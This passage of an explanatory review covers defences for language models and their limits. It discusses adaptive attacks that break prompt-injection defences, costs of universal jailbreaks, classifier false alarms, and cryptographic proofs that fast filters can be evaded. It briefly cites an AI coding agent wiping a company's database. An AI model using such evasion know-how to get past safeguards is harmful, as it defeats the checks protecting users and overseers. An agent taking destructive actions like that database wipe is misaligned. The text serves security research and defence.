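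Those attacks did not take the filter into account. Wang and colleagues also wrote attacks that did, and at most 1% succeeded. They reported a much stronger test as well, in which an automated attacker knew the defence and had a large computing budget. The attacker succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter and 93% against the next best defence in that test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) likewise broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the reported success rate was near zero in most of the original tests.

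### Limiting what an agent may do

A defender who can't rely on catching every injection can still limit the damage. An agent that summarises emails needs permission to read them but not to send any. If it has no tool for sending email, an injection that tells it to forward private messages will fail, however persuasive it is and whether or not anyone notices it.

Tool Filter has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data. This reduced successful attacks from about 42% to under 7%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 68.0%. Some of that loss is inherent to the method, because an agent asked to do whatever an email requests can't choose its tools until it has read the email. An attacker can also still misuse the tools that the task requires. For example, an injection could make an email agent write a false summary.

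The first of the ten principles in Casper and Mindermann's companion report on agents is least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the access it needs. They also recommend sandboxing, which confines an agent to an environment so that it can affect little outside it. Such limits help against attacks and also against accidents, such as one in July 2025 when an AI coding agent wiped a company's database.

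### How well safeguards held in 2026

By the end of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but finding them took more work than before for some models and some kinds of request. Experts needed about forty times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. A UK government statement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes an increase from minutes to several hours.

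A determined attacker can still spend several hours on an attack, and automation can reduce the human effort again. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Protection also varies widely between companies. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for them below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI used about 1,500 attacks, mostly taken from published work, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview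 with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave. It deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's refusals, so a persistent attacker might need less than $14,000.

A system that does well on such a test can still have a serious gap. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the US government restricted it three days later because of a jailbreak related to cybersecurity. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that users regained access on July 1, after Anthropic addressed the problem.

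In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for either of two newer models. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, matched or outperformed its predecessor on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. A developer can accept a more permissive model if detectors stop the misuse, but the model then offers less protection when the detectors fail.

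### Who bears the cost of false alarms

A service with a million queries a day would refuse 500 of them at the newest classifiers' refusal rate of 0.05%. Some of those are real attacks, but when attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false positive rate is small. The average rate also doesn't show which queries are refused. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If chemistry and biology made up 1% of queries and accounted for all the refusals, the service would refuse one in twenty queries on those subjects.

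Developers sometimes accept false alarms on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses, because the model's greater skill in cyberattacks justified a wider safety margin. They still raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch.

Developers can also set different thresholds for different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the same model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and organisations that do beneficial work in them can apply for access. Vetted researchers then face fewer needless refusals, but anyone who steals their accounts also gets the model with looser safeguards.

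## When detection is impossible and mitigation is not

Many of the detectors described so far failed because they relied on a false assumption or were poorly tested, and a better detector might have succeeded. But cryptographers have constructed tasks for which no efficient detector can tell an attack from an ordinary input. On some of these tasks, a defender can still give correct answers on the attacker's inputs.

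The central result comes from Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*. They let the attacker submit any input, with no perturbation budget, but limit each side's computation and the number of labelled examples it can collect.

### A game with three moves

1. The defender trains a model f and sends it to the attacker, but may keep some information private.
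2. The attacker studies f and sends back a batch of inputs. The attacker can collect examples too, but fewer than the defender used for training.
3. The defender examines the batch, possibly with the help of some fresh examples, and decides whether to flag it.

In defence by detection, the defender only decides whether to flag the batch, and the answers come from f. In defence by mitigation, the defender also returns a new list of answers, y, which may differ from f's. Let e be the share of wrong answers that the defender tolerates, and δ a small probability of failure. Both defences must meet three conditions:

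- **Correctness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of f on ordinary inputs is at most e.
- **Completeness:** the defender flags a batch of ordinary inputs with probability at most δ.
- **Soundness:** for every efficient attacker, there is at most a probability δ that the defender accepts a batch in which more than a share e of the answers are wrong.

Soundness applies to f's answers in defence by detection and to y in defence by mitigation. An attacker is efficient if the computation it uses grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

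These definitions are looser than the ordinary meanings of "detection" and "mitigation." A defender that detects may ignore attacks on which f's output is correct, and a defender that mitigates may flag some attacks and correct the rest.

### Why the two defences are equivalent for classification

A defender can turn a defence by detection into a defence by mitigation by returning f's answers together with the detector's verdict. To turn a defence by mitigation into a defence by detection, the defender runs the mitigating defence and compares its answers y with f's. The new detector flags the batch if the mitigating defence flags it, or if y and f's answers differ on more than a fraction 4e of the inputs.

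Suppose e is 1% and a batch has 1,000 inputs. On an ordinary batch, f and y each almost always contain at most 20 mistakes. They then differ on at most 40 inputs, and the detector accepts the batch.

Suppose an attacker finds a batch on which f makes more than 70 mistakes. If the two lists differ on at most 40 inputs, y contains more than 30 of those mistakes. But the mitigating defence almost never accepts a batch with more than 10 mistakes in y, so the new detector catches nearly every such batch. Its guarantee is somewhat weaker, since it tolerates 7e instead of e, but it needs hardly any extra computation.

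Tramèr's theorem also connects detectors with robust classifiers, but it requires an exhaustive search. Gluch and Goldwasser avoid the search because their mitigating defender may reject inputs, whereas Tramèr's classifier must always answer. Their result therefore doesn't provide a fast way to turn a detector into a robust classifier. It also assumes an honest trainer, so it doesn't conflict with Goldwasser and colleagues' method for removing backdoors without detecting them.

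### A task with many right answers

The comparison works only if each input has a single correct answer. Two good models asked for a poem about the sea will write different poems. That difference doesn't show that either model failed, and a detector that flagged it would flag almost everything.

Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task on which they could prove that no detector of any kind works. Each input has a level. Answering an input at level k takes about k training examples, and a correct answer is itself a valid input at level k + √k or higher. Half of the ordinary inputs are at level 1, a quarter at level 2, and so on, so high levels almost never occur by chance.

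Suppose the defender trains f on 10,000 examples, and f can answer inputs up to about level 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The attacker gives f an input at level 1, then feeds each answer back in as the next input. After about 200 rounds, the attacker has an input that f can't answer. The attacker needs hardly any examples for this, because f produces each new input. To answer that last input, the defender has to reach only about 100 levels higher, and 100 fresh examples are enough.

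Training f on 10,100 examples from the start would not help, because the attacker could repeat the procedure on that model until it failed. The extra examples are useful only if the attacker never gets a model trained on them. The defender could even collect them in advance and keep them secret.

The proof relies on three cryptographic tools:

- **Unforgeable signatures** make examples scarce. The examples supply signatures that nobody can produce without a secret key, and reaching level k takes k different ones.
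- **Zero-knowledge proofs** let an input at level k show that its maker had k signatures without revealing them. The attacker therefore can't extract signatures from f's answers and combine them into a still higher level.
- **Fully homomorphic encryption** hides the level. Anyone can compute on the encrypted input and get an encrypted result, but can't read either one without the key.

Half of the ordinary inputs are encrypted, so the attacker sends the difficult input in encrypted form half the time and ordinary readable inputs the rest. A detector that flags the difficult input must then flag ordinary encrypted inputs about as often. The detector could compute in encrypted form whether f's answer is wrong, but it couldn't read the result. A mitigating defender can instead compute a good enough answer in encrypted form for every encrypted input, easy or difficult, and return it without learning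 whether f would have failed.

The trainer might try to make the attacker stop too early by making f better at encrypted inputs than at readable ones. A special form of the encryption prevents this by letting the attacker decrypt f's answers to inputs the attacker made. Detection then fails even if the detector has far more examples than f was trained on and the attacker has only a small, fixed number.

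### How much more computing one side needs

In October 2026, Gluch, Goldwasser and a third author, Struss, released a new version titled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* It defines an attack as transferable if every defender with a given amount of computing power answers its inputs badly and can't distinguish them from ordinary ones.

One of their classification tasks shows how such an attack can work. Each input contains a public encryption key, a readable bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. On ordinary inputs the two bits are equal, so a model that copies the readable one is always right. The attacker chooses the two bits independently, so they differ half the time. Without the secret key, no efficient defender can tell when they differ, so detection fails. Such a defender also can't do much better than guessing the label,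 so mitigation fails too, as the equivalence requires.

Other tasks are easy to defend. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is "high" above some unknown threshold and "low" below it. The defender places f's threshold somewhere between the highest "low" example and the lowest "high" one, and flags every input in that gap. With 1,000 examples, the gap covers about 0.2% of ordinary inputs on average. All of f's mistakes lie inside the gap, so the defender catches every successful attack, however much computing power the attacker has.

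For any two-label task that a model can learn with modest computing, they prove that at least one of these statements holds, apart from logarithmic factors and the cost of running the model:

- An attacker with computing S has a transferable attack against all defenders with computing √S.
- A defender with computing S can withstand all attackers with computing √S.

The proof treats the contest as a game in which each side picks a program of size about √S. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that one side has a good random mixture of programs. About √S programs are enough to approximate that mixture, and their total size is about S. Nobody knows whether a smaller gap than the one between √S and S would suffice.

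This result builds on *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), which included a third possibility, a watermark that proves who owns a model. Its rule of thumb is that a defender with computing power T² can succeed against an attacker with T whenever a defence exists under the paper's assumptions. If a defender with that much computing power fails, that is evidence that a transferable attack exists.

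In practice, T² operations is an enormous budget. A good graphics processor can carry out 10¹⁴ operations in about a second. If T is 10¹⁴, the rule would give the defender 10²⁸ operations, which would take a thousand such processors about 3,000 years.

The guarantee is also weak. If the model's ordinary error rate is 1%, the defence counts as a success when it either answers fewer than 25% of attacks wrongly or flags attacks and ordinary inputs at rates that differ by just 0.005 percentage points. An operator who normally flags 1% of inputs would need to see millions of attacks to notice that difference.

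### Computing after the input arrives

The new version also contains a second generative task, which uses computing steps instead of signatures. Each input records the state of a long calculation that nobody can speed up much by running parts of it in parallel. If the input is at step k, a correct answer advances the calculation by √k steps.

Any model that the defender fixes in advance fails as before, because the attacker sees it before choosing a difficult input and can run it on its own answers until it gets stuck. An "active" defence waits for the input and continues from the state in that input. If the attacker and the trained model together can reach only about step 10¹², the defender needs about a million more steps.

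This task has no transferable attack and no fixed defence, so the either-or result for classification doesn't extend to generation. In classification, waiting brings no such advantage, because a defender could turn an active defence into a fixed one by flagging inputs on which the active defence and the model disagree.

Gluch and Goldwasser connect this idea to the AI industry's shift towards using more computing for each answer. But their active defence calculates the answer from scratch, without the trained model, so the proof doesn't show that the same model becomes more robust when it reasons for longer. They also acknowledge that Croce and others found no gain in practice from defences that compute after the input arrives. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that extra computing helps mainly when the contents of attacked inputs are close to the training data, and attackers have a strong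 incentive to look for inputs that aren't.

### Filters that run much faster than the model

Many companies place a small filter in front of a large language model to block harmful prompts. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some models, every such filter must miss some harmful prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and an efficient way to write prompts that make it produce harmful output but that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones.

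The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- The filter has much less computing time than the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computing, which nobody can shorten by using more processors.
- There are many possible innocent prompts. Otherwise, the filter could keep a list of them and reject everything else.
- The filter doesn't use the model's weights. Its developers may question the model during training but can't look inside it.

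The attacker and the model don't need to share a secret, so any user could send such a prompt. Making the filter stricter wouldn't solve the problem, because it would reject innocent prompts as often as these harmful ones. The filter may still catch every other kind of harmful prompt.

Letting the filter rewrite prompts does not necessarily help. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that make limited edits, provided that a suitable text watermark can survive the same edits. They also show that a filter on the model's output can fail even if it has more computing power than the model. This second result applies only when the harm is very hard to recognise from the answer itself, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients, and not when the answer plainly contains instructions for a weapon.

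### How far the results apply to real systems

Ball and colleagues argue that their theorem matters most to outsiders, such as a regulator who polices a company's model without seeing its weights. The regulator's filter has to work whatever is inside the model, so a single model that defeats all fast filters rules out a general guarantee. They also point out that companies use filters much smaller than their main models, because a large filter adds cost and delay. They conclude that developers should use at least as much computing for safety as for capability, and that auditors need access to the weights.

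Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) extends the result to any system that relies on filters, but the theorem shows only that some models defeat all fast filters. The model in the proof also has a special mode for recovering hidden instructions. Ball and colleagues reply that researchers have found unexpected harmful modes in real models, but accept that these don't match the one in the proof. Quanta Magazine also reports that an attack inspired by the theory later worked on several commercial systems.

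Another reason for caution is that the theorem requires the filter to run for much less time than the model. Usually, if the model runs for t steps, the filter must run for fewer than about tᶜ, where c is between 0 and 1. If c were 1/2 and the model ran for 10¹² steps, the theorem would cover only filters that run for fewer than about a million steps. A filter with a hundredth of the model's computing is far above that limit, so the theorem may not apply to it. The gap would widen, however, if the model reasoned for longer about a prompt while the filter still read it once.

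The tasks that separate detection from mitigation are even more artificial. Nobody has shown that summarising a document or answering a medical question has anything like their hidden levels. Gluch and colleagues can turn any two-label task into one with a transferable attack, but only by attaching an encrypted bit, which photographs don't naturally have, to every input and letting that bit change the correct label.

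Sceptics can also cite a proof by Głuch and colleagues that every task of bounded VC dimension has a defence, even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The threshold task is the simplest case. The proof offers little reassurance about large neural networks, which can fit so many different labellings that the bound is of little practical use.

The reason for the separation carries over best. When many answers are acceptable, a defender may be able to produce a safe one without deciding whether the input was an attack. DataFilter already works this way, but a strong adaptive attacker can still usually beat it. So the fact that mitigation works on one task doesn't make it reliable on the tasks people care about.

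The filter theorem leaves designers the option of looking inside the model. Anthropic's linear probe does this, so the theorem doesn't rule out its success. But undetectable backdoors show that access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee success.
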